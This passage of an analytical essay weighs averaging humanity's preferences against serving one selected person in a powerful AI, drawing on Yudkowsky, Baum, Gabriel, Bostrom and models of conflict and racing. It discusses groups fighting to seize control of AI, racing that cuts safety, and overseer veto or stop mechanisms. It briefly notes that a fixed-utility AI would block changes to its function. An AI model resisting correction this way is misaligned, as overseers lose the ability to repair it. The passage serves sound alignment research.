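- Self-appointment: Ana builds the AI and gives it her own preferences.
- Choice without a reason: the designers take the first name in a telephone directory.
- A fair lottery: everyone has an equal chance, and Ana wins.
- Choice for merit or by consent: the designers pick Ana because she is wise and kind, or because the others have agreed to her.

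The second premise is plainly true of self-appointment. Ana's reason for choosing herself is that she would like the result, and Ben could give the same reason for choosing himself. The premise is also true of the directory, though for a different reason. The designers may not be favouring anybody, but someone called Zimmerman can complain that his name gave him no chance of being chosen.

A lottery does give Zimmerman a chance. Merit can also be a good reason for choosing someone, if people agree on what it is and who has it. Consent would be better, but Ben and Chloe would probably not agree to Ana's control, which gives them nothing, when the compromise M is worth 0.7 to each of them. Nobody could collect consent from eight billion people either, some of whom are infants. The objection is strong against self-appointment and choice without a reason, but it needs more argument to rule out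 other ways of choosing.

### Advice with the names deleted

Yudkowsky gave several versions of the objection in 2004, mostly aimed at self-appointment. He calls the programmers of a powerful AI "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. A critic might answer that people disagree about fairness itself. Dennis, for example, says it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky asks what the critic, as a third party, would want a programmer to do about people like Dennis, without trying to refute Dennis himself. The critic can't reply "give the world to me", because Yudkowsky will delete the critic's name from any advice before he reads it. Even a completely selfish critic should then recommend ignoring claims like Dennis's, since somebody else would benefit from them.

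Deleting names works much like the anonymity condition that d'Aspremont and Mongin used to derive equal weights. It excludes "serve Ana" but not "serve the tallest person in Leeds", which is just as bad if that person is Ana, so the programmer would also have to reject tailor-made descriptions. Even then, "draw a name at random" and "serve whoever is wisest" are still allowed. If Ana is selfish and can't appoint herself, she will recommend an average over an even draw only if a good compromise exists, which is the efficiency argument again.

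In a second thought experiment in the same paper, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear ruining the future of Islam. One of them proposes that they work out what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew with the same job, and then follow it themselves. They can't tell him to implement the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen. They need advice that would correct deep errors he can't see in himself, and the best way to persuade him is to point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

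Yudkowsky thinks the terrorists would tell him to rely on what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer, and to include everyone in the world, since they couldn't get him to include only Muslims. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want him to extrapolate people's wishes far enough for the rest to convert. He says he would give the terrorists the same kind of advice, and that he follows it himself.

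This excludes favouritism towards a group as well as towards a person. A Muslim programmer could delete his name from his advice and still recommend counting only Muslims, but an atheist would never accept that advice. However, the two sides might also agree to toss a coin between their creeds. They agree to include everyone partly because they expect different results. The terrorists expect humanity to embrace Islam, while Yudkowsky seems to expect atheism. They are like the two duellists, each of whom agreed to fight because he expected to win. Yudkowsky is open about this, and hopes the terrorists will keep imagining that Islam will triumph so that they aren't tempted to interfere.

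Each side also has a better reason to agree. It might be the one in error, and would then want the AI to correct it. But Yudkowsky assumes programmers modest enough to admit they might be wrong. Someone certain that no amount of reflection could improve his beliefs would have no reason to take part.

In a later version from Arbital, Alice has to persuade Carol that an AI should follow Alice's extrapolated volition instead of Bob's. She can't just appeal to morality and justice, because Bob can do the same. She has to convince Carol that her volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with Carol's. At that point, they might as well extrapolate everyone's volition. Arbital calls this the obvious *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

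Carol may have an answer. Suppose there are five people, and Alice, Carol and a friend of theirs value option A at 1, while Bob and his brother value it at 0. All five value a compromise at 0.9. An averaging AI chooses the compromise, because A's average is only 0.6. An AI that serves Alice chooses A, which Carol prefers. A majority of the group, including Carol, therefore has a selfish reason to support Alice. Alice's control still fails the first premise, because Bob and his brother have no reason to accept it. But that is an argument about fairness to Bob, so it can persuade Carol only if she already cares about fairness.

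### Whether a fair lottery is enough

If Ana appoints herself, Ben can ask why the AI serves her and not him. If she is chosen by a fair draw, the answer is that he had the same chance and she won. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the appeal of this answer with a case in which there is one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think a doctor should toss a coin rather than simply give the kidney to one of them.

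In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper of almost the same name, Diamond (1967) used this as an objection to adding up people's utilities. The total is the same whichever patient gets the kidney, so a planner who maximizes the expected total is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to the first patient. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake".

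The philosopher John Broome replied that if fairness matters, we should include it when we describe the results. "The first patient gets the kidney after a fair draw" is then a better result than "the first patient gets the kidney as a favour", so a planner can prefer the coin toss without breaking any rule of expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply but object that it doesn't tell us exactly how to redescribe the results or whether we can do so without contradiction.

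Broome also argued that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something they can't share, a lottery is fair because it gives them equal chances as a substitute for equal shares. This argument works for a kidney that two patients need, but there would be no reason to toss a coin if a drug could restore both almost to full health. The argument is weaker for picking one person to control an AI, because people can share influence over an AI, and a compromise such as M may be available.

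One can also build the value of fair chances into the rule for combining utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep the strong Pareto condition and replace independence with two others:

- If the group is indifferent between two options, it doesn't matter which of them gets the higher chance in a lottery. Chances of 1/3 and 2/3 are as good as 2/3 and 1/3.
- If the group is indifferent between two options but its members disagree about which is better, the group prefers an even draw to either.

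They prove that the group must then rank lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, which means that it contains squares or products of those utilities. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the expected utilities of Ana, Ben and Chloe, a simple example is:

*W* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *ab* + *bc* + *ca*

| Choice | Expected utility for Ana, Ben and Chloe | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| A, without a draw | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
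| Even draw among A, B and C | 1/3 each | 1.33 |
| M, if it is worth 0.3 | 0.3 each | 1.17 |
| M, if it is worth 0.7 | 0.7 each | 3.57 |

The draw scores higher than giving Ana her favourite outright, as Diamond wanted. But when M is worth 0.7, it scores far higher than the draw, and it must score higher because all three people prefer it. Someone who fully accepts Diamond's objection therefore has a reason to choose the draw over naming Ana, but not over a good compromise.

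An AI would also have trouble applying the formula. Once the draw has picked Ana, giving A to her scores 1 and holding another draw scores 1.33, so the AI would keep drawing no matter who won. To stop, it would have to count the earlier draw as part of the result, much as Broome suggests. In 1975, Harsanyi answered the objection by arguing that valuing artificial lotteries leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but still defend a preference for fair draws.

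Bradley and Stefánsson favour another explanation, that people can value chances as goods in themselves. A patient may then value a half chance of a kidney at more than half the value of the kidney. If so, a planner who adds up the value of each person's prospects will prefer the coin, and averaging can be kept in a modified form. But this would make random selection better than M only if Ana, Ben and Chloe each valued a one-in-three chance of their favourite at more than 0.7.

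John Taurek took the idea of equal chances further in his 1977 essay "Should the Numbers Count?". In his example, one person needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, so that all six have an even chance. He didn't think the five should automatically get the drug, because each person can lose only their own life.

This reasoning undermines random selection as well as averaging. Suppose 99 people want a hospital at site X, Ana wants it at site Y, and everyone cares equally. Averaging picks X. Letting one randomly chosen person decide gives X a 99 per cent chance, whereas Taurek's coin would give it only 50 per cent. Random selection therefore still lets numbers count, because the person chosen is more likely to come from the larger group. To avoid this, a supporter of random selection would have to give one dissenter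 an even chance of overruling everybody else, which is hard to accept for decisions about a whole society.

A patient who loses the toss for the kidney keeps her legal rights and her place in the queue for the next kidney. Taurek's patients may die because the drug is scarce, but the toss gives nobody power over anyone else. If Ana's preferences govern everything from now on, Ben keeps only what she wants him to have, and he never gets another draw.

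An equal chance doesn't seem enough to justify that. Suppose two people toss a coin to decide which will own the other as a slave. The toss explains why the loser rather than the winner is the slave, but not why either should be one. Similarly, a fair draw explains why Ana has control and Ben doesn't, but it gives Ben no reason to accept that anyone should have so much control over everyone else. The first premise requires such a reason.

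A supporter of the lottery can point out that some decisions are permanent under either method. If an averaging AI chooses A, Ben gets nothing for just as long as he would if he lost the lottery. That is true, but the averaging AI counts his loss, and a larger loss could have changed its choice. Under the lottery, his loss counts only if the winner cares about it.

The designers could reduce the risk by drawing a new person for each decision. Over 300 decisions, Ana, Ben and Chloe would each win about 100 times, and almost certainly between 75 and 125 times, whereas a single draw would give one of them all 300. This works less well for eight billion people. With one decision every second, each person would win about once every 250 years on average. The first winner might also use their turn to cancel the later draws. A rule could forbid that, but then no winner would have complete control.

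Yudkowsky makes a related argument about mistakes that nobody can undo. He prefers starting with a collective process to having an AI give each individual their own wish, as some people had suggested. A collective process could later switch to individual wishes if people wanted it to, but separate individuals couldn't rewrite the whole arrangement. The argument applies even more clearly to choosing one person's preferences. An AI that serves everyone could hand control to Ana if everyone wanted that, but an AI that serves Ana will share control only if she wants to.

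### Decisions that come before any average

Averaging requires unexplained choices of its own. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides them into three groups:

- Standing: whose views count.
- Measurement: how the AI finds out what those views are.
- Aggregation: how it combines them.

The designers can't leave these decisions to the AI. To ask people who should count, it would already need to know whom to ask, how to interpret their answers and how to combine them. Baum compares this with the history of voting in the United States and elsewhere, where women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

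Measuring people's preferences is difficult because their behaviour often conflicts with their opinions. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast, although this uses more energy. A self-driving car that copied her driving would go fast, while one that followed her answers to a questionnaire would go slowly. Measurements can also vary enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people value a gain if it comes later. The annual discount rates ran from −6 per cent, which makes future gains *more* valuable than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worthless. Much of this variation seems to come from the researchers' methods.

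Designers who ask what people would want after more reflection still have to choose how long people reflect, and whether they do so alone or together. Yudkowsky prefers a model in which people grow up together, because social life can make them nicer. Baum answers that groups also suffer from conformity and favouritism, and that individuals working mostly alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

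Some problems of aggregation remain even when the AI has put people's utilities on a common scale. One person may believe that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If neither will accept any trade-off, each has in effect an infinitely strong preference, and the AI can combine the two only by misrepresenting at least one. An AI may also give people unequal influence without anyone planning it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it. By talking to it repeatedly, a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many others didn't want. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

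Choosing one person's preferences avoids only the problems of aggregation. An AI that serves only the environmentalist still has to decide whether to go by her driving or her opinions. The designers also make an extreme decision about standing when they choose her, because nobody else's views count at all.

Baum concludes that combining people's views can reduce how much the designers impose their own, but can't eliminate it. Designers therefore can't avoid ethics by asking society. He also thinks the choice of who counts may matter more than whether the AI combines people's views or follows an ethical theory its designers chose beforehand.

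### Who counts, and for how much

Who has standing can change which option an AI chooses when it averages preferences. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe can use up a resource now, which is worth 1 to each of them, or save it, which is worth 0.6 to each. Seven people who will be born later get 1 each if the resource is saved and nothing if it isn't. If only the living count, using up the resource averages 1 and saving it averages 0.6, so the AI uses it up. If all ten people count, the averages are 0.3 and 0.88, so the AI saves it.

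Baum gives several cases in which it isn't obvious whose preferences should count. About a quarter of all people are under 15, so excluding children would silence a large group, though their parents would speak for many of their interests. Most people would like to exclude murderers and psychopaths, but ideas about who is mad or dangerous have changed greatly over time. AI systems may one day deserve to count too. People could then copy them until the copies outnumbered humans, and designers would have to either exclude the AI systems or let their preferences outweigh humanity's.

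There are also many ways to weight those who do count. A commenter on the Arbital page lists five, each with an imaginary supporter:

- Equal weight for every living person.
- Equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Weight in proportion to current influence in the world, which a rich woman supports.
- Equal weight for every human who has ever lived, which an old-fashioned man supports.
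- Weight for the people who would have existed in future generations, which a mother of many children supports.

The commenter thinks that whichever of these you chose, people could argue for another. Suppose you became dictator of the world and wanted to treat everyone decently. You might divide all resources equally among the living or leave them where they are, and people could reasonably object to either.

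Deleting the supporters' names doesn't help, because none of the five rules contains a name. A veil of ignorance would help more, since the rich woman wouldn't know she was rich. But someone would first have to decide who is behind the veil. If you might turn out to be a cow, or a person born in 2300, you will choose differently from someone who is certain to be a human alive today. Impartiality means giving equal treatment to everyone who counts, but we need some other reason to decide who counts.

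Arbital defends giving every living person equal weight and giving no direct weight to anyone else. It argues that if people would care about animals after reflection, their extrapolated volitions will protect animals anyway. If they wouldn't, giving animals a vote might be a mistake that nobody could correct. Animals' volitions could also be very strange once extrapolated, and might lead to a world in which some animals ruled over others that suffered.

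Arbital admits that these two reasons would equally support counting only the people who build the AI, since the builders could care about everybody else. It therefore relies mainly on a third reason, fairness between people who disagree. Someone who wants the designers to build in protection for animals from the start is asking for more than an equal say, and should instead use some of their own influence on protecting animals. Animals, unlike people, also can't support the project or resent it.

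How well averaging protects animals depends on how many people care about them. Suppose a farming practice raises the utility of each of 95 people by 0.01 and lowers the utility of each of five others, who dislike it, by 0.3. The total gain is 0.95 and the total loss is 1.5, so an averaging AI ends the practice. If only three of the hundred people dislike it, the gain is 0.97 and the loss is 0.9, so the practice continues however much the animals suffer.

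Arbital treats the dead in a similar way. The living can decide to include the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, but he can't object if they don't. Arbital does count young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, even though they can't support or oppose the project. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead. The children and tribes will also live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might object if they were left out.

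These reasons support different boundaries. If people count because they can object, an uncontacted tribe shouldn't count. If they count because they will live in the future the AI shapes, people born in the next century should count too. "Everyone alive now" is a simple boundary, which helps when people have to agree on one, but it doesn't follow from a single principle.

Yudkowsky cares a great deal about future people, who may number in the trillions or more. He wants to protect them through people alive today, because the future will develop from what people value now, and he thinks the present generation should make some of the key decisions. Baum warns that people tend to value the future less than the present, so an AI will probably neglect future generations unless its designers give them standing from the start.

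Their disagreement is partly about which preferences the AI uses. Baum's evidence concerns what people want now, while Yudkowsky wants to know what they would want after learning and thinking much more. The warning is therefore most serious for a plain average of present preferences. But giving future people a direct vote creates another problem, because the AI's own decisions affect who will be born. It could raise its score by making sure future people were easy to please, much as Hibbard's first formula rewarded an AI for altering people.

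### Arbitrary rules and arbitrary people

A supporter of selection can reply that if the designers can't give everyone an acceptable reason for choosing Ana, they can't give everyone one for choosing "all living people, equally weighted" either. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and expects the programmers' choices to have large effects whether they like it or not. If we reject every design that contains an unexplained choice, we have to reject them all, so to compare averaging with selection we need to know how much difference those choices make and whom they favour.

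In the example with the compromise M, M wins under a wide range of weights, so the designers can choose it with confidence even if they can't justify exactly equal weights. The choice of a person always matters there, because Ana, Ben and Chloe would each choose something different. But in the example with the resource, it makes no difference which of the three the designers pick, since all of them want to use it up, while a decision to count future people changes the result.

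A simple rule usually gives designers less room to favour themselves. Yudkowsky would let programmers try another way of combining humanity's wishes if one failed, but suggests a limit of about three attempts, because trying many versions until one suited them would be a kind of gerrymandering. He calculates that a choice among three gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a yes-or-no choice. By the same measure, naming one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits. But bits measure how many options the designers have, not how much depends on the choice. Whether to count animals is a one-bit choice, yet it could matter far more than which of two similar neighbours the designers name.

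Rules can also hide favouritism. "Give 98 per cent of the weight to people born in Ana's village on Ana's birthday" is formally a rule, though few rigged rules would be so obvious. Everyone would notice if the designers named Ana, but hardly anyone would notice if they chose the starting probabilities for a normalization so that people like her had more influence.

So a rule is fairer than a person's preferences when the designers adopt it without regard to who will gain and everyone the AI affects has some influence under it, not merely because it is a rule. Averaging over all living people does well by this test for Ben and Chloe, who would have no influence if the AI served only Ana. It does no better than choosing one person's preferences for a child born in the next century, who must rely on other people's goodwill in both cases.

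### Principles that people with different values could share

Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks the main task is to find principles that are fair to people who will go on disagreeing about morality. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) therefore looks for agreement on principles instead of starting with a formula for combining preferences. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, many reasonable people wouldn't be convinced, and an AI that followed it would impose it on them. Likewise, Ana might be very wise and right about everything, and still be unable to give Ben a reason for her control that he could accept.

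Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is an *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for agreement on a principle that people support for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, for example, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm, so they don't specify what an AI should aim for. Rights to goods such as health care would provide more guidance but have less support.

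Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these words required. Private companies had written many of the guidelines, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

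His second approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might want it to help the worst-off most. His third is to combine people's views, either continuously, as an averaging AI does, or by debating and voting on principles. Voting again raises the questions of who votes and how, and people might need another vote to settle those. Gabriel doesn't expect a perfect procedure, but thinks people could compare imperfect ones through public debate. He wants a process that gives nobody an "arbitrary advantage" and includes everyone who is willing to cooperate, which would exclude Dennis if he insists on owning the world.

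Shared principles don't settle whether an AI should choose A, B, C or M, so Ana, Ben and Chloe still need a rule for that. But like Rawls's basic liberties, the principles can limit the options before any rule applies. A ban on slavery would protect Ben both from a lottery winner and from a majority that outweighed him in an average. Principles can also protect those who have no vote, such as the animals and people not yet born that Gabriel mentions. Exactly whom the designers count matters less when the AI is allowed to do less to anyone.

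A real vote would add people's actual endorsement, which the designers can't supply by themselves. Gabriel argues that this endorsement gives principles a legitimacy that justification alone wouldn't. An equal average and a fair draw both treat Ben impartially, but if the designers impose either without asking him, he can still object that he had no part in choosing it.

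## Whether a shared objective removes the motive to fight for control

If designers impose an average on Ben without asking him, he may do more than object. He may try to take over the AI, or to build his own first. The third main argument for combining people's preferences is that it leaves him less to gain by this:

- If an AI will serve whoever controls it, every group able to seize control gains by doing so.
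- If an AI will serve everyone, whoever builds it, that gain shrinks.
- Groups put less into a fight when they have less to win.

A shared objective should therefore reduce conflict. This argument doesn't depend on anyone caring about fairness, so it might persuade a selfish person who dismisses the arbitrariness objection.

### Agreeing on a procedure instead of a result

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for proposing coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the "initial dynamic", his name for the procedure an AI starts with. That procedure wouldn't mention political parties or decide who rules Australia. The random numbers used to start the program might make someone ruler of Australia, but nobody could tell which numbers would, so he saw little point in fighting over them.

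Yudkowsky was less sure that a shared objective would remove the motive to fight for control. He did not know whether projects would still have anything to fight over, even leaving out those run by people like Dennis, who wants to own the world, and those too careless to suspect that they might be wrong. He expected the remaining projects to admit this uncertainty to one another and cooperate in the meantime.

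The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His example is a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Neither would be happy with a compromise such as letting girls go to school until the ninth grade. But like Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers, both might let humanity's extrapolated volition decide, because each expects it to support their own view. Arbital compares such cases to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI to assume the other's figure or one halfway between, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence.

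Extrapolated volition has this attraction, but averaging as such does not. If an AI averages what people want today, the Taliban member and the humanist can both foresee something like the ninth-grade compromise, and neither can hope to win outright. And Arbital concedes that agreement is easier before the AI produces an answer and one side learns it will lose.

### What a fight costs

A standard economic model of conflict, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, shows how much effort a shared objective could save. Suppose four equal groups want control of an AI that is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and effort is lost whether or not the group wins.

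If one group spends *x* units of effort and the others spend *y* in total, its expected gain is 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. One more unit raises its expected prize by about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², so it keeps spending until this falls to 1. When all four groups spend the same amount, *y* is 3*x*, and the condition becomes 300*x*/(16*x*²) = 1, which gives *x* = 18.75. Each group spends 18.75 for a 1/4 chance of 100, which is worth 25, so it nets 6.25. Together they spend 75 to fight over 100. With ten groups, they would spend 90 in total and net 1 each.

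If the four groups could enforce an equal split, each would keep the full 25. They would have to enforce it because a group that spends even 1 when the others spend nothing wins the whole prize and nets 99.

A promise to share can help even if people only partly believe it, because the gap between winning and losing determines how much each group spends. Suppose each group thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the winner, whoever it is, will share equally. A loser then expects 0.8 × 25 = 20, and the winner expects 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40. With a gap of 20 instead of 100, each group spends 3.75 and nets 21.25.

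An enforced lottery would also prevent the fight and is also worth 25 to each group in advance, so the argument doesn't by itself favour averaging over random selection. But after the draw, three groups have nothing, and reopening the fight would be worth 6.25 to each of them. Under averaging, each group has a quarter of the prize and wouldn't give it up for that. Fixed selection does worst, because the groups left out never had a chance and will probably fight over who is named.

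### Diminishing returns and unlimited ambitions

The model so far assumes that a quarter of the prize is worth a quarter as much as all of it. Groups may value shares differently. If *s* is a group's share, three possibilities are:

| Value of a share | Value of a quarter | Net value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100√*s* (diminishing returns) | 50 | 6.25 |
| 100*s* (proportional) | 25 | 6.25 |
| 100*s*² (increasing returns) | 6.25 | 6.25 |

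An equal split is worth eight times as much as fighting to a group with diminishing returns. But a group with the increasing returns in the last row has no reason to prefer the split, and a group that cares even more about having everything will fight.

These curves also determine whether averaging leads to an equal split. In the first case, splitting the prize equally gives a total of 200 and giving it all to one group gives only 100, so an averaging AI splits it. In the second case, every division gives a total of 100, so the AI is indifferent between sharing the prize and giving it all to Dennis. In the third, giving everything to one group produces the highest total. The argument therefore works only if most people have diminishing returns or a separate rule fixes each group's share.

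Bostrom thinks ordinary selfish people get diminishing returns from resources at the scale of galaxies. If the observable universe is otherwise uninhabited, it contains more than one empty galaxy for every living person. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

Bostrom also describes exceptions. Two people who each want to be the richest person alive can't both succeed, however much there is to share. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to that part of his book, summarizes another exception, which is that returns may diminish less in future if resources can buy extra time to live instead of entertainment that nobody has time to enjoy. Even then, Bostrom expects most people to prefer a certain 2,000 extra years of life to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble averages 3,000 years.

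Moral ambitions are harder to satisfy. A utilitarian who wants to fill galaxies with happy people values a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one, and someone who wants the whole world to follow one religion may regard a quarter of it as a failure. A reader's comment on the Arbital page makes the same objection. Growth may remove the conflict among people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. Such people are probably more common in the groups most likely to fight for control of an AI than in the general population.

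### Racing and safety

Groups that never attack one another can still do harm by hurrying. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can get ahead by cutting precautions. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

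A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, so a large µ means skill matters more than corner-cutting.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε, three things follow:

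1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ.
3. It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that value is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With four teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent when *e* is 1, 50 per cent when *e* is 0.5, and zero when *e* is 0.25.

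The paper's proposals for reducing enmity include building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A shared objective lowers *e* in the model, because I lose less when a rival wins if its AI would serve both me and its builders. In this example, the teams take full precautions once a rival's success is worth at least three quarters as much to them as their own, so *e* doesn't have to reach zero.

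What the teams know also affects the risk. For four teams and µ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 75% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 80% | 68% |
| Every team's capability | 80% | 61% |

Teams take more risks when they know how their capability compares with their rivals'. A weak team knows it must cut corners on safety to win, and a leader cuts them when a rival is close behind. This matters for a shared objective because checking what a rival's AI will do may also reveal how advanced it is. But the table suggests that inspection is often still worthwhile if it reduces enmity. If full inspection halved enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 75 to 61 per cent, even though all the teams would know each other's capabilities.

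We shouldn't take these percentages as forecasts. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that safety and capability trade off as neatly as the model assumes. Customers may reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. He values the model mainly for testing assumptions and prompting better models. The model's conclusion about enmity is more robust than its numbers, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to take risks to win.

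A team may also mind losing for reasons unrelated to whom the AI serves, such as wanting the profits or the fame, or distrusting its rivals' engineering. Bostrom raises this last worry about projects that all claim to be implementing humanity's extrapolated volition. Suppose the four groups in the contest all sincerely intend to share equally, but each thinks its own AI is 90 per cent likely to work and any rival's only 50 per cent. Each group then values its quarter share at 22.5 if it wins and 12.5 if a rival does. Because of this gap of 10, each group still spends about 1.9 on beating the others. That is a tenth of the original 18.75, so the shared objective removes most of the motive to fight, but not all of it. At least some of these groups must be wrong about their chances, and Bostrom suggests that they find a more reliable way than fighting to settle who is right.

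### Who would sign

One objection is that the argument persuades only people who are already willing to honour other people's wishes, and they may not fight anyway. Dennis, who isn't willing, has no reason to sign an agreement that gives him one eight-billionth of the world.

But many people fall between these two types. In *What?*, an online discussion of whose volition an AI should extrapolate, one participant points out that everyone would prefer an AI to extrapolate only themselves, their friends and the authorities they trust. On this view, people include others mainly as a compromise. The four groups in the contest are in this position, since none cares about the others but each gains 18.75 from an enforced split. The objection does show that good intentions can't replace enforcement, because a selfish group that signs an agreement will cheat if it can.

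Selfish groups also have no reason to include people who can't fight back. Suppose three of the four groups form an alliance to split the prize without the fourth. They hope for 33.3 each, but the fourth group now has nothing to lose and fights them. If the alliance is three times as effective at fighting as the fourth group, it wins with probability 3/4. After subtracting what it spends on the fight, it nets 56.25, or 18.75 for each member, which is less than the 25 each would have had by including the fourth group. If the alliance is more than about six and a half times as effective, its members do better by excluding the fourth group.

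Selfish groups can leave out young children and uncontacted tribes even more easily, unless relatives would fight for them. Bostrom suggests this is less of a worry in a broad alliance, because it contains more people with ties to outsiders and its members give up less by sharing with them. If 90 per cent of people are already members, including everyone else on equal terms takes at most 10 per cent of what the members have.

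### Weights that follow bargaining power

Giving everyone's preferences equal weight takes influence away from the people who have most of it now. The commenter on the Arbital page observes that those people include almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation a peaceful project needs most. The commenter argues that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect.

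In the contest model, suppose one of the four groups is twice as effective per unit of effort as each of the others. If they fight, the strong group wins with probability 4/7 and nets about 32.7, while the others net about 2 each. An equal split would give the strong group only 25, so it prefers to fight. The same is true of any group more than 5/3 times as effective as each of its three rivals.

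An unequal agreement can prevent this. If the strong group gets 40 and the others 20 each, all four do better than by fighting. Economists use the term *disagreement point* for what the parties get if they fail to agree, which here is the result of the fight. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point. If the parties can divide the prize in any way and the value each places on a share is proportional to its size, they split what they save by not fighting equally. The fight would waste about 61, so each group gets its disagreement payoff plus about 15. The strong group gets 48 and each of the others about 17.

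The strong group gets nearly three times as much as each of the others only because it would do better in a war, which is far from treating people equally. Real institutions often make similar concessions. Every member state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but five countries have a veto in the Security Council. Letting strength determine the outcome can also start the fight earlier, because groups that expect their share to depend on their power will build it up before they negotiate. And a group can improve its position by threatening to make disagreement worse for everyone else.

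With diminishing returns, the split needed to prevent a fight is closer to equal. If a quarter of the prize is worth 50 to the strong group, it will accept equal shares unless it is more than about three times as effective as each of the others. Groups are also more likely to accept equal shares if they sign early. If the four groups know that one of them will become twice as effective but not which, a fight is worth about 9.7 to each on average, so they all prefer an equal split. *Superintelligence 28* lists this uncertainty about who would benefit most among Bostrom's reasons for collaborating early, but adds that it is hard to interest anyone in a project that doesn't yet seem important.

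Arbital proposes giving the people who build the AI a veto instead of a larger share. The AI would first work out what everyone wants after reflection, with equal weights. Then it would work out what the contributors to the project want, weighted by how much each contributed, and let them approve or reject the first result without amending it. They are supposed to reject it only if it is too horrible to allow, not because they hope for a better deal. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down.

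A veto reassures builders who fear what everyone else might want. It does little for the strong group in the example, which doesn't find 25 horrible but thinks it can get 32.7.

### Making the promise binding

An agreement to average everyone's preferences has to last until one group builds the AI, and that group has to keep to it afterwards. Before the AI exists, the other groups can inspect the project or keep enough power to punish the builders for breaking the agreement. But they need to be able to tell an AI that serves everyone from one that only appears to, and even the builders may not be sure which they have.

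Once the AI is running, it might itself enforce an agreement to average everyone's preferences. As Yudkowsky notes, an AI that maximizes a fixed utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function, since changing it would lead to less of what the AI now pursues. This protects each person from others who later regret the agreement, but it also prevents anyone from repairing the function if the designers measured people's preferences badly. If the designers keep a way to repair it, people again have a reason to fight over who controls the repairs.

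The same tension affects testing. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build an AI to follow what everyone would want after reflection, look at the future it plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They may override the plan if they can see it, but if they refuse to look, they won't notice an error that is about to destroy them. Arbital suggests letting one person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". That person could still stop the AI but couldn't steer it towards a result they liked better, so a group that wanted a particular future would gain little by bribing them.

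All of this assumes that builders can give an AI the objective they intend. Yudkowsky thought it much more likely that careless, well-meaning researchers would build an AI that pursued something nobody wanted, and he regarded arguments about what terrorists would make it do as a distraction from that danger. Without reliable control, the prize that the contest model assumes does not exist, but people who wrongly believe it does will still fight over it.

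### AI-enabled coups and developers' rules

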